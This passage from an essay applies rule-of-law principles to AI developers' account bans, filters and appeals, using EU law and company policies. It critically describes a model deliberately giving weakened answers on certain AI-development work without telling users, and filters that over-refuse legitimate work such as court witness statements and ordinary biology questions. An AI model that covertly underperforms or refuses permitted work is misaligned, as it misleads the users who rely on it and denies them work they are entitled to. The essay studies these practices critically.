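To use Articles 20 and 21, the translator would also need the service to be an online platform, meaning one that spreads users' information to the public at their request. Lorente and Gardhouse think private prompts fail this test but custom GPTs pass it. Paying users can set up these versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and publish them for others. A teacher who lost a published Latin tutor could therefore take a dispute with OpenAI to an independent body, while the translator, who had lost much more, could not. The Act gives the strongest procedural rights to people who publish, whether or not they depend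 on the service.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, a category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives ChatGPT search an average of about 185.6 million monthly users in the six months to 30 September 2026, up from 120.4 million a year earlier. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights, elections and minors.

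The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). Stan's *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (2026) reports that the designation covers information retrieval but not the chat function. The two are hard to separate in use because ChatGPT automatically determines when to search, which it does for 46% of queries according to a figure cited by Lorente and Gardhouse. Vermeulen and Lemoine, in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), think the risk assessment might still include the chat function as a "related system". The Commission can also investigate such systems, according to its press release, which the business association EACCNY reposted.

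For the translator, the designation changes very little. It brings audits and gives researchers access to data, which may uncover a filter that blocks too many court documents. But the duty to give reasons applies to hosting services, and the right to outside review applies to online platforms. The designation doesn't settle whether the service is either of these. Stan also points to a possible drawback of the platform label, which carries a liability shield. Under the Act, a host is generally not liable for illegal material that users store unless it knows about it. The shield would presumably not cover what the model writes, so this drawback of giving users a right to reasons may be smaller than it sounds.

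OpenAI's own reports suggest that it accepts some of these duties. Its report for 2024 covered ChatGPT accounts it had closed for content-related violations. The company's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists the ordinary chat service among the services it covers, and says that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. It does not specify which decisions, so a user whose account was closed can't tell from the letter whether she may challenge the closure.

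Smaller developers face the same uncertainty. Anthropic calculated that, in the six months to 31 October 2025, it had well under the 45 million EU users that would make it a very large service. But Articles 14 and 17 also apply to some types of small service.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an older European statute, may help the translator more. It restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. A company may sometimes make them, for instance where a contract requires it, but must then let the person reach a human, give her side and contest the result. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed on suspicion of fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court found their part little more than symbolic. Like the drivers, the translator needs her account for work and lost it to an automated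 system. She would have to show that losing one assistant affects her about as seriously as losing Uber affects a driver, which is harder when she can switch to another.

### What brought the duties about

No court appears to have published a judgment in 2025 or 2026 ordering an AI developer to reopen a user's account or explain its closure, and no legislature appears to have created a general duty to serve AI users. The contracts may be part of the reason, since few people will sue when the terms limit their claim to $100. The translator's lawyer would have to argue by analogy from cases involving innkeepers, doctors and football fans.

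She could most easily argue that the developer offers its service to the public at large. Open access counted against the innkeeper, and it was the starting point in the stadium case. But open access can't be enough on its own, because then every café would owe its customers a hearing. The German court also asked how much of ordinary social life the ban closed off, and the decision in *Potvin* depended on whether a doctor could still practise. Both courts considered how exclusion affected a person, which is a better guide to dependence than the number of people who use a service.

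The importance of market position depended on the kind of claim. It was central to Nagle's case and would have strengthened Potvin's, but it did not help Catherine Jackson, because she had sued under the Constitution. The translator would do best to rely on contract, data protection or common law, and to find out whether other developers would refuse her too. If they would, her case would be much closer to Nagle's and Potvin's.

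The private bodies that lost these cases did so despite having no coercive power. Except for the innkeeper, they mostly remained free to make rules and choose whom to deal with, as long as they had a reason and were willing to give it. In *Marsh*, where the Constitution limited a private owner, the state had prosecuted someone on the owner's behalf.

The law doesn't settle what a company ought to do. Jackson lost because the power company was privately owned, and the ruling is no evidence that it was right to cut her off without warning. Conversely, a tiny photo-storage site in Europe must give reasons when it closes an account for breaking its content rules, even if the user stored only a few unimportant photos there and has copies of them.

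## What would rule-of-law values require of an AI developer, and what do developers do now?

Suppose an AI developer owes its users everything on Fuller's and Waldron's lists of rule-of-law principles, whether or not a court would enforce them. Theorists devised these principles for parliaments and tribunals, so the company would have to turn them into decisions about filters, software releases and support queues. Some of the resulting duties would cost it almost nothing. Others would be expensive, or would help the people its safeguards are meant to stop.

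### The same rules for everyone

A company can treat customers differently and still satisfy generality. A law that lets only pharmacists dispense morphine is general because it picks out a class by a relevant feature and anyone who trains as a pharmacist can join. Similarly, a developer can let a hospital's assistant discuss lethal doses while blocking the topic in a homework app. The developer violates generality when it makes or lifts a rule for one customer because of who that customer is.

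Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, lets security researchers and life scientists apply for access with adjusted filters. This works much like the pharmacist's licence if the company decides applications by its stated criteria and tells rejected applicants why.

The policy also lets Anthropic agree to different restrictions with certain governments, based on their public mission and legal powers, if it judges the safeguards adequate. This can be justified, since a public health agency may properly do things with personal data that would be alarming in a private firm. But a power to relax rules for chosen parties, case by case, resembles the dispensing power James II used to exempt individual Catholics from laws that barred them from office. The English Parliament condemned his use of it in 1689. Anthropic could address much of this objection by publishing which rules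 it would relax and for what kinds of agency, without disclosing individual contracts.

Experiments raise a smaller problem. Software companies often give half their users a new version to see how it performs. Random assignment singles nobody out, but if the new version has a stricter filter, two translators at neighbouring desks can be subject to different rules, and neither can find out why. This difference seems harmless when the company is testing how much reasoning time to give a model, but it would be much harder to defend if the company were testing what gets an account closed.

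### What may stay secret

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long behaviour specifications, which is more than most companies disclose about how they instruct their staff. They disclose less about the layers around the model, such as the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer or a business customer places ahead of the user's first message. In May 2025 xAI's assistant Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and started publishing Grok's prompts so that outsiders could spot another such change.

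Filters have written rules too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a separate "constitution" for the company's biology filter, a set of rules that distinguishes permitted questions from restricted ones. Anthropic consulted internal and external experts when it rewrote the rules, but the post only outlines them. The company has an obvious reason for caution, because a detailed account of where the filter draws the line would help someone trying to make a pathogen.

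*Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984), by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, offers a way to think about such secrets. It distinguishes conduct rules, which tell the public how to behave, from decision rules, which tell officials what to do about people who have broken conduct rules. Dan-Cohen imagined the public and officials in separate soundproof rooms, so that lawmakers could tell each group something different. The public would hear that threats never excuse a crime, which would encourage people to resist threats, while judges would hear that they should acquit a defendant if an ordinary person would also have given in. Real legal systems have a little of this separation because few people know what goes on in court. Dan-Cohen accepted that it is in tension with the rule of law.

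In these terms, a usage policy contains conduct rules, while the instructions to a filter are decision rules. Dan-Cohen's judges are secretly more lenient than the public rule, which does no harm to a person who obeys it. But if a company's secret rule is harsher than its public one, a user can do everything the company asked and still lose her account. A secret rule is therefore much easier to justify when it is more lenient than the public one.

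Hiding methods of detection is also fairly easy to justify. Tax authorities publish the rules on deductible expenses but not the formula that selects returns for audit. An honest taxpayer who learned the formula would file the same return, while a cheat would file a different one. A developer could apply the same test, under which it should tell users anything that would change how an honest user behaves. Users need to know that they may not ask for malware, but not which phrases trigger the filter. By this test, the company should have warned the translator that rewording a refused request could count as evasion. The warning would have given little away, since people who regularly bypass filters already know this.

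An AI developer can't keep a filter's boundary entirely secret, because each block reveals a little of it. An attacker can map the boundary by sending thousands of variations, while a translator with one document learns almost nothing about it. Explaining each block in detail would speed up the mapping, but naming a broad category would reveal very little. Anthropic already tells software developers which type of filter stopped a request, according to its *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*.

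### The hidden limit on Fable 5

Anthropic went well beyond hiding its methods when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, because the model would give users deliberately weakened answers without telling them if they asked for help with certain work on building advanced AI models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the paragraph that disclosed this in the 319-page system card, the document in which the company reports on a model's safety. According to the passage quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026), the company would weaken the answers by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings.

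Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that enforcing the ban through safeguards would avoid helping those most willing to break the terms. After an outcry among AI researchers, Anthropic apologised by the next day and promised to make the limit visible.

The company had published the rule, in a sense, but users could not tell when it was being applied to them. Ready, who trains small models for a travel business, pointed out that a programmer who got a bad answer would not know whether the model had made a mistake, the problem was insoluble or a hidden policy was the cause. An honest programmer who knew the policy was the cause would have looked for help elsewhere, so keeping it secret fails the taxpayer test. The equivalent for the translator would be an assistant that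 translated the witness statement badly on purpose instead of refusing it, and she might have sent the result to the law firm.

Goldman also quotes Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI. He objected instead that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. His objection concerns who gets the technology, so a clear, public rule with the same effect would not have resolved it.

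### Changing the rules, and saying so

The translator can plan her week only if the assistant refuses on Friday roughly what it refused on Monday. But a strict demand for stability would stop a company from closing a dangerous loophole. If somebody discovers how to make a model design a nerve agent, nobody would want the company to give users 30 days' notice before fixing it. Legislatures face the same difficulty and sometimes pass emergency laws that expire unless renewed. A developer could likewise act at once, tell users the same day what kind of request the change affects, and set a date to review it.

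Most changes are less urgent. A stricter reading of an old rule on violent content could wait two weeks, and so could the removal of a popular model, though OpenAI gave no warning when it first withdrew GPT-4o. Relaxing a rule needs no notice, since an assistant that answers more questions doesn't disrupt anyone's plans.

Developers are better at announcing changes to their documents than changes to their models. Anthropic announced its November policy on 8 October, five weeks before it took effect, and promises an email when it updates the policy. Businesses that build on a model can often choose a dated version and stay on it for months, but people using the ordinary app usually get whatever version the company is running that day.

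A developer can also give notice when it applies a restriction. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes how this works for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Automated checks examine every request for offensive hacking techniques, biology that could serve both medicine and weapons, attempts to copy the model, and a narrow range of AI development. If a check flags the request, an Opus model, which is less capable, usually answers instead. The user sees a notice and a label showing which model replied. She can turn off automatic switching, and then a flagged request pauses the conversation so that she can edit her message.

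This is far better than what the translator got on Tuesday, because the user knows that a filter intervened and can still continue in some way. She may not know what triggered it. The checks cover everything the model reads, including web pages and files, so a sentence someone else wrote can trigger a switch.

At launch, Anthropic deliberately blocked nearly all biology questions on Fable 5, so a person who asked about her blood test could easily be switched to the weaker model. Anthropic says that without this broad block, it would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, it introduced a narrower filter that cut switches to the weaker model on biology questions by about 85% in its own tests. The formal principles don't forbid a very broad restriction if the company announces it, and the November policy states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

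The charges are harder to defend. If a filter for biology, copying or AI development stops a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic still bills the user, to disrupt coordinated attacks. It points out that these filters produce the fewest false positives. But a virologist working on a vaccine may not count as a false positive, because much of her subject falls within the restricted area and the filter may be meant to stop her. The charge is presumably small, but she is paying a deterrent aimed at attackers when nobody has accused her of anything.

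### What counts as cruelty to a model

Anthropic's November policy forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The company's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) lists this ban among the changes, most of which clarify older rules. Anthropic intends the ban for extreme cases of repeated cruelty without any discernible purpose, according to the announcement, which Goa (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects*. The company exempts ordinary frustration, dark creative themes, and testing and research.

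These exemptions make a vague rule fairly clear, but the company put them in the announcement instead of next to the rule, where a worried user would look first. The company could easily move them.

The penalty could also be clearer. Claude can end an abusive conversation, an ability Anthropic first gave to two of its models in August 2025. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, calls this the primary means of enforcement and notes that the policy does not explicitly mention banning users for abuse. However, the policy's general enforcement clause covers every rule and allows the company to suspend or terminate an account.

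When Claude ends a conversation because a user is cruel to it, Claude is both the supposed victim and the judge. That would be unacceptable in a criminal court, but it hardly matters here because the user loses one conversation and can start another. If Anthropic began closing accounts over cruelty to Claude, a person would need to read the conversation first.

### When models read the same rule differently

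The policy also forbids users to promote, trivialise or glorify graphic violence. Any human reader would see that a witness statement about a stabbing does none of these, but a filter that has learned to react to mentions of knives and blood may flag it anyway. A rule can therefore be clear enough for the people who have to follow it and still produce erratic results when a machine applies it.

He and colleagues measured how much models disagree about what a principle requires. They took 56 principles from an earlier constitution for Claude and asked five openly available models whether the answers in real conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the 56, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Disagreement was highest, above 85%, for principles about equal treatment and about wanting only what benefits humanity.

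These figures look worse than they are, because one differing answer breaks a consensus of five. If each model independently departs from the usual answer in 13% of cases, all five will agree only about half the time (0.87^5 ≈ 0.50). Five human judges might agree no more often when applying a rule about benefiting humanity. The models in the study are also old now, and a company normally trains its assistant with one model it has chosen as judge, not a panel.

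The remedy the study tested is probably of more lasting interest. Lawyers have conventions for reading unclear rules, such as keeping closely to the words or looking to the purpose. The researchers adapted twelve of these conventions and had the models apply them, one at a time, to the five most disputed principles. Models given no instruction on how to read a principle disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five, as measured by average entropy. A developer could therefore make its rules more predictable, without changing them, by publishing how it wants the model to interpret them.

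### Do models follow their published specifications?

Two studies from 2025 compared models' behaviour with the documents that are supposed to govern it. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues broke developers' specifications into more than 100 statements, wrote prompts to test each one, and examined 16 models from six developers. Each developer's own model judged the answers of its other models. This favours the developer, which can't easily object that an outsider misread its rules. Even so, the researchers found gaps in compliance of up to 20%.

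In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests in which two legitimate values conflict, such as a business's profits and fairness to its customers, and tested twelve models from four developers on them. The models' responses differed substantially in over 70,000 cases. Five of the models were OpenAI's and were supposed to follow the same Model Spec. When the responses of those five differed sharply, all five broke the specification 5 to 13 times as often as in other cases. Three models used to judge compliance gave only moderately consistent verdicts, with an agreement score of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

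The study used deliberately difficult requests, so it doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter violations. It does suggest that much of the problem is in the specification's wording. If a specification tells a model to assume good intentions and to avoid causing harm, but not which takes priority, some questions will have no answer that satisfies every reader of the specification.

Companies have replaced the models in both studies, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's assistants. The methods are still useful, because a developer could run such a test on every new version and publish the result with the specification.

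No developer can promise perfect congruence between its specification and its model's behaviour, because the model may answer the same question in two ways. Fuller would not have demanded this. He thought most of his principles were goals for lawmakers to strive towards, because nobody can say exactly how clear or stable laws must be. He thought publicity could more easily be a strict duty, since a ruler either publishes a rule or doesn't. By the same reasoning, a developer should always tell users what it forbids, and should keep working to make its model follow its specification more closely.

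### Eleven million closed accounts

Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024. In the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*, it banned 11.4 million, or about 63,000 a day. That is nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months.

| | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.1 million | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
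| Appeals | 36,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,500 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.3% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Overturned as a share of appeals | 4.2% | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned as a share of bans | 0.14% | 0.12% | 0.37% |

The bottom row shows that fewer than 0.4% of Anthropic's bans were overturned on appeal, but the share that were wrong could be higher. Suppose a company closes a million accounts. Scripts created 950,000 of them to send spam, and nobody will ever appeal those bans. The other 50,000 belonged to real people, of whom 10,000 had done nothing wrong. Of these 10,000, 4,000 appeal and 3,600 succeed, while the other 6,000 give up or move to a competitor. The company has overturned 0.36% of its bans, but it was wrong in 1% of all cases and in 20% of those involving a real person. The overturned share would also be 0.36% if the company had made only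 3,600 mistakes and corrected every one.

The share of appeals that succeed is no better an estimate of the error rate. People who know they are innocent are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the figure too high. But the company judges its own decisions, and if it rejects good appeals, the figure will be too low. Some reversals may also be of bans from an earlier period.

The jump from 3.3% to 10.6% needs an explanation. Anthropic may have been banning more people by mistake, reviewing appeals more generously, or receiving appeals from different kinds of users. The counts are consistent with all three. The company could estimate its error rate by drawing 1,000 bans at random and having people who don't know the original reasons review them again. If 50 turned out to be mistaken, the true rate would probably be between about 4% and 6.5%.

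### Notice, reasons and a reply

Anthropic usually hears a user's side only after banning her. She can then log in and fill out an appeal form, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. Users of its individual plans can still export their data after a ban for breaking the usage policy, which might matter more than the appeal to someone in the translator's position.

The November policy lowered the threshold for acting against users. Under the earlier wording, which ConductAtlas preserves, Anthropic could suspend or terminate access if it learned that a user had violated the policy. Now it may do so if it suspects a violation. Suspicion is a sensible basis for a warning or a temporary limit, as it is for police questioning, but the new clause also makes it enough for permanent closure. The company's consumer terms already allowed it to act on a belief that a user had broken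 them, so the practical difference may be small.

If a business uses Claude to help decide whether to evict a tenant, dismiss a worker or stop somebody's benefits, Anthropic requires a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation to review it before the business acts. The business must also tell the person affected that AI played a part. Anthropic doesn't require this review for certain decisions wholly in the person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim. These are good rules, close to what Waldron would want. Anthropic doesn't promise its own users the same protections before it closes an account, and at 63,000 bans a day it could hardly provide them for everyone.

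The company can answer that losing Claude is much less serious than losing a home or a job, which is true for most users. It is less obviously true for a freelancer who works with Claude all day, and the policy's own list includes suspending a worker among the decisions serious enough to require human involvement.

### Appeals or audits

The legal scholar evelyn douek doubts that individual appeals are the right model for decisions on this scale. *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) is about social media, where companies make millions of decisions a day, mostly by machine. She argues that lawyers picture content moderation as a series of small trials, each about one post, and so focus on giving the losing party an appeal. But the most important decisions come much earlier, when a company chooses how sensitive a filter should be, which mistakes it would rather make, and how many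 Burmese-speaking reviewers to have. An appeal doesn't change those choices. It also happens only if someone complains, and the people a filter harms most may never do so.

She would rather have regulators make companies explain how they design and check their systems, separate the staff who enforce the rules from those who handle growth or government relations, and submit to audits. The translator's case supports this view. If the translator wins her appeal, the company reopens one account, but the filter still misclassifies descriptions of violence as threats, and the next week it flags a court interpreter in Porto. A reviewer who sees the two appeals a month apart may treat both as isolated errors, whereas an auditor who ran 500 witness statements through the filter would find the fault in an afternoon.

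But even if an audit shows that the company wrongly closes only one account in a thousand, and that no competitor does better, the translator still has no account and nobody has listened to her. Waldron's argument from dignity counts against treating her as an acceptable error. No audit would reveal why she split up the text, but she can explain that she had a deadline and the assistant had refused the text without giving a reason.

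This reply is convincing for closures but weak for refusals. If a company spent its money on hearings for refusals, it would have less for finding out why its filter makes mistakes, so douek's approach is better there. For closures, a company needs both hearings and douek's approach, and they help each other, since auditors can use successful appeals to decide where to look.

### What this would cost in the translator's case

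On Tuesday, the company could have shown the translator a one-line notice that a filter for violent content had stopped her request and that repeated attempts to get around it might put her account at risk. It could also have included a button to report a mistake. These features would be easy to add because the software already identifies which filter fired, and an attacker would learn very little from them. If the company had tightened the filter overnight, it could have posted a short public note saying so.

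The following week, the company could have suspended her account instead of closing it. Professional regulators sometimes suspend doctors while they investigate a complaint. A suspension protects other people immediately, so the company can give reasons and hear a reply without letting a possible attacker continue. Meanwhile, she could have downloaded her glossaries. If the company suspected a serious crime, it might reasonably withhold some details or even the download, but it should not treat every user as though they were planning one.

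Human review costs more, though less than one might expect. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per appeal, 398,000 appeals take about 66,000 hours, or roughly 74 people working full time for six months. At $50 an hour, that is $3.3 million. Reviewing all 11.4 million bans would take about 2,100 people, most of whom would spend most of their time on spam accounts. It would be better for the company to review closures in advance only for accounts with a long history of ordinary use. If these made up 2% of the total, it would need about 42 reviewers, and the translator's account would be among those reviewed. A small developer could not afford that many reviewers, but it would also close far fewer accounts.

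Explaining every refusal in detail would be expensive, and it would show attackers how the filter works. Keeping old models running so that nothing ever changes would tie up computers that other users need. The translator might most want an assistant that treats Tuesday's witness statement exactly like Monday's, but no developer can offer that yet. A developer could still test each new filter on a few hundred court documents before releasing it, and delay the release if too many were refused.

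## Is the rule of law the right remedy for private AI power?

A developer might have the resources to give the translator a warning, a suspension instead of a closure, and a person to read her reply, yet still object to a duty to provide them. Some of the company's fiercest critics would also object, because they think a fairer appeals process doesn't address the real problem. Tamanaha doubts that the rule of law covers private power, but someone who thinks it does could still consider it a poor remedy.

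### House rules

Google once accepted advertisements for wine but not spirits. Its co-founder Sergey Brin explained in 2004 that this was "just a personal preference". Google owed nobody a better reason, and a distiller could advertise elsewhere. In *Online Account Terminations/Content Removals* (2021), Eric Goldman and Jess Miers defend internet services' freedom to make such house rules, which restrict things that are legal but unwanted. Miers worked at Google when the article appeared but wrote in a personal capacity.

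One study covers 62 American court rulings, up to March 2021, on accounts that internet services closed or content they removed. The services won every case that reached a final result, about 90% of the time at an early stage such as a motion to dismiss. More than half the plaintiffs had no lawyer, but those who had one did no better.

Goldman and Miers want the law to keep letting online services enforce their own house rules. Services compete partly by forbidding different things, and a duty to carry all lawful content would impose one standard on all of them. Companies would also have to decide exactly what is lawful, whereas now they can act against a persistent harasser before the messages amount to a crime. Without house rules, they argue, abuse and spam would drive away ordinary users, and then advertisers.

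Much of this argument doesn't apply to the translator's complaint. The witness statement was in a private draft, so it couldn't drive anyone away. Goldman and Miers are also arguing mainly against laws that dictate what a service must carry, and the formal principles don't dictate that. Google's rule about spirits was whimsical, but Google could publish it and apply it equally to every distiller, which is all that publicity and generality require. Legality also allows a company to sell an assistant that refuses every description of a wound, as long as the company tells its customers.

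Goldman and Miers's point about procedure is harder to answer. Services decide quickly, usually without evidence or argument from the people involved, so they can't match a court's accuracy. Goldman and Miers don't want services to try, because it would be slow and expensive. They also expect many more lawsuits if users have a real chance of winning. Florida's 2021 law allowed damages of up to $100,000 when a platform moderated inconsistently or failed to tell a user about a ban.

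Suppose one in a thousand of the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 led to a lawsuit, and each lawsuit cost $20,000 to defend. The company would spend $228 million in six months, about 70 times the estimated $3.3 million for having a person spend ten minutes on every appeal. It might well start turning away anyone who looked risky. These effects are a good reason not to enforce a duty of fair procedure through large damages claims. A regulator could instead order the company to reopen an account or return the user's files. The effects of lawsuits are a much weaker reason to reject the duty itself, since a company doesn't need a court's accuracy to tell a user which rule it thinks she broke.

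The company can also say that it needs to experiment. A limit on how often it could change its rules, like Florida's for platforms, would delay fixing an over-strict AI filter as well as adding a new restriction. But a legislature could require stability only where the company punishes people. The developer could then adjust the model's answers daily, but would have to give notice before it started closing accounts for something it used to allow.

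### Duties that grow with power

Small developers have a separate complaint, which is that rule-of-law duties would take a larger share of their revenue. Suppose an appeals system costs at least $500,000 a year to run, however few people use it. That minimum is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $5 million and 0.01% for one that earns $5 billion. A large developer might welcome a duty to run one because it keeps newcomers out.

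The natural reply is to ask more of companies that have more power. Goldman and Miers (2021), in *Regulating Internet Services by Size*, accept that such distinctions can make sense, because larger firms may do more harm and newcomers can less easily afford compliance. But they find flaws in every measure of size. Age is unreliable because a newly spun-off company can already be huge. Staff numbers mislead because online services can grow without hiring, or can use contractors. Stock market value depends on investors' expectations. Counting visitors would class Wikipedia's operator as very large, although it had only about 250 employees in 2021. They recommend combining measures such as revenue and usage, averaging them over at least a year, and giving companies time to comply after they cross the threshold. They add that exempting small firms doesn't fix a bad rule.

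AI developers are even harder to measure. A developer that sells its model to other businesses may have 2,000 customers who serve 50 million people, and one that publishes its model's weights may not know how many people use it.

Size is also a poor guide to a company's power over a particular person. A twelve-person firm might run a specialised assistant for court interpreters, and the courts might accept documents only in its format. An interpreter who lost access would suffer more than most people who lost ChatGPT, yet any sensible size threshold would exempt the firm.

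A legislature can avoid much of this problem by setting duties according to their cost. Even a firm of twelve people can publish its rules, tell a user which rule she broke and let her download her work. The law could require outside audits and human review within a deadline only from companies that are large or whose users have no alternative. The Digital Services Act already takes a similar approach. It requires hosting services of every size to give reasons for their restrictions, but exempts most small platforms from running a complaints system.

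The test of whether a person has nowhere else to go would be hard to apply. As with California's test in Dr Potvin's case, a company couldn't be sure beforehand whether it owed anyone a hearing.

### The critics of digital constitutionalism

Digital constitutionalism is the project of applying constitutional principles, including the rule of law, to technology companies. Suzor and De Gregorio both contribute to it. Its critics mostly think these companies have too much power, and they worry that constitutional language makes this power look respectable.

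Costello (2023), in *Faux ami?*, compares the label to a false friend, a foreign word that looks familiar but means something else. Costello's minimum for a constitution includes respect for basic rights, limits on whoever rules, and a way to enforce those limits. The rules must also be clear, accessible, prospective and not arbitrarily enforced, and the people under them must be able to rely on them and challenge a ruler who breaks them. Companies tend to advertise their respect for basic rights and leave out the other requirements.

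Costello's main example is Meta, which called its terms of service a "Statement of Rights and Responsibilities" when it was still named Facebook, and later created the Oversight Board. If Meta ignored the Board's decisions, it would breach at most a contract or a code of corporate governance. Meta can also blame the Board for an unpopular decision, while the Board can blame Meta for the dispute. Costello would call these arrangements "private policy", and fears that users will assume they have protections that don't exist.

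Several items on Costello's list are close to Fuller's and Waldron's principles. The complaint is that companies claim credit for legality without providing it, which is a reason to make the duties binding. It also gives the translator reason to ask who can make a company obey the result of any appeals process.

Terzis goes further in *Against digital constitutionalism*, rejecting the story that technology companies became powerful because the law was absent. The European Commission approved Google's purchase of the advertising company DoubleClick, for instance, and the General Data Protection Regulation accepts direct marketing as a legitimate reason to process personal data. Hale and Austin made related points about property and company law. Terzis adds that constitutional debate narrows what people argue about. They discuss whether a form lets them opt out of having their words used by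 OpenAI, but not whether OpenAI may build a private product out of public material at all. Companies settle the larger questions when they design their products, and users have no say. Terzis argues that constitutionalising this arrangement would entrench the inequality and protect it from popular control.

By the time the translator gets a hearing, her company has already decided to let software close accounts and to keep customers' glossaries on its own servers. Even a flawless appeal would change neither decision, so Terzis is right about the limits of a hearing.

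It is less clear that hearings make the larger questions harder to raise. Workers who win a right to a hearing before dismissal don't usually stop asking for better pay. If 500 translators each received a written reason citing the same filter, they would have better evidence for a campaign against it. That danger is greatest when a company offers its own procedure as a substitute for legislation. Terzis also offers little to the translator, who needs her glossaries this month, and concedes that a say in design is unrealistic because the large companies won't allow it.

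Yilma (2025), in *Reimagining digital constitutionalism*, replies that the critics have mistaken the companies' part in digital constitutionalism for the whole project. Yilma, a founding member of the Digital Constitutionalism Network, traces the idea to digital bills of rights, which are declarations of people's rights online. A survey by Redeker and colleagues found that civil society groups had proposed more than two-thirds of them. Brazil turned one into a statute in 2014. Nigeria's legislature passed another, but the president did not sign it.

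On this account, most such documents never claimed to be constitutions. Campaigners wrote them to gradually push governments and companies in a better direction, and sometimes succeeded. Yilma credits the wave of documents that followed Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance with influencing the General Data Protection Regulation and United Nations resolutions on privacy. Yilma advises scepticism about companies' own versions, but doesn't think their constitutional wording is necessarily a problem.

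This is a good answer to anyone who thinks companies invented the idea, but a weaker one to Costello, because a Facebook user has to deal with Meta's version, whoever wrote the others. Exhortation has also had mixed results. Google and Microsoft contributed to the Contract for the Web, a set of nine principles launched in 2019, but Yilma says it seems to have faded into the background since.

### A constitution for Claude

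Anthropic calls its behaviour specification for Claude a constitution, which raises a milder form of Costello's worry. The company acknowledges in the document that the legal sense of the word can mislead, and says it means something closer to what makes up Claude's character, as in "a strong constitution". It addresses the text mainly to the model and promises users less than Facebook's title seemed to promise. It also instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, which is a limit of sorts on the company.

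The document falls well short of Costello's list, though. Anthropic writes it, interprets it and can amend it, and users have no way to enforce it. Someone who saw the word "constitution" in a news story might reasonably suppose that they could invoke it in court. If the translator's assistant were Claude, the terms of service and the usage policy would govern her account, and neither would give her a claim if Claude departed from its constitution.

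Anthropic also uses the word "constitution" for its biology filter's rules, which is odd because those rules are mostly secret, however good the security reasons. Changing the name wouldn't resolve much, since OpenAI chose the plainer title "Model Spec" and still likened the document to a constitution. The worry about calling these documents constitutions would become serious if a company cited one to legislators as a reason not to give users enforceable rights.

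### More competitors, or a regulated utility

Competition law would reduce the company's power rather than regulate how the company uses it. An authority could require developers to hand over a banned user's files in a form that rivals can read. That could save the translator in the earlier example most of the 420 that the account closure cost her. If the authority also stopped the leading firms from buying promising rivals, the quality gap that accounts for the rest of her loss might shrink too.

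Hovenkamp's *Antitrust and Platform Monopoly* considers mandatory interoperability, which requires competing systems to work together, as one possible remedy for platforms. For AI assistants, this could let a translator keep her glossaries wherever she liked and have any assistant read them.

Competition would therefore remedy most of her financial loss. But she still wouldn't learn why the assistant refused the witness statement or get a hearing, and rival assistants might refuse it too. Costello observes that competition law can increase the number of private authorities in a market but can't turn a contract into a constitution. The translator would have more companies to choose from, but each could still ban her without a reason. That would matter little if she could switch companies in an afternoon, but a great deal if they shared lists of banned users.

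Kimmelman and Cooper (2015), in *Antitrust and Economic Regulation*, treat competition law and regulation as complementary tools for digital communications platforms. They think the platforms' owners have the opportunity and the incentive to abuse their position. Under utility-style regulation, a regulator requires a company to serve everyone who meets reasonable conditions, and may also approve those conditions and the price. This could help the translator with the closure. Catherine Jackson lost her constitutional case against the power company, but Pennsylvania's utility rules now provide part of the protection she sought by requiring ten days' written notice before most shut-offs.

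A utility regulator would find Tuesday's refusal much harder to deal with. Every household gets the same electricity, so a duty to supply it is easy to define. A duty to supply answers would require officials to decide which answers, and after *Moody v. NetChoice* the developer could object on free-speech grounds. It would also give officials considerable leverage over what assistants tell people. When the Commerce Department moved against Fable 5, one confidential letter was enough to take the model away from everybody. A regulator with standing authority over assistants would have to act through public rules and give reasons. Otherwise, the translator would be subject to the regulator's arbitrary power instead of the developer's.

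### Who writes the rules, and who judges

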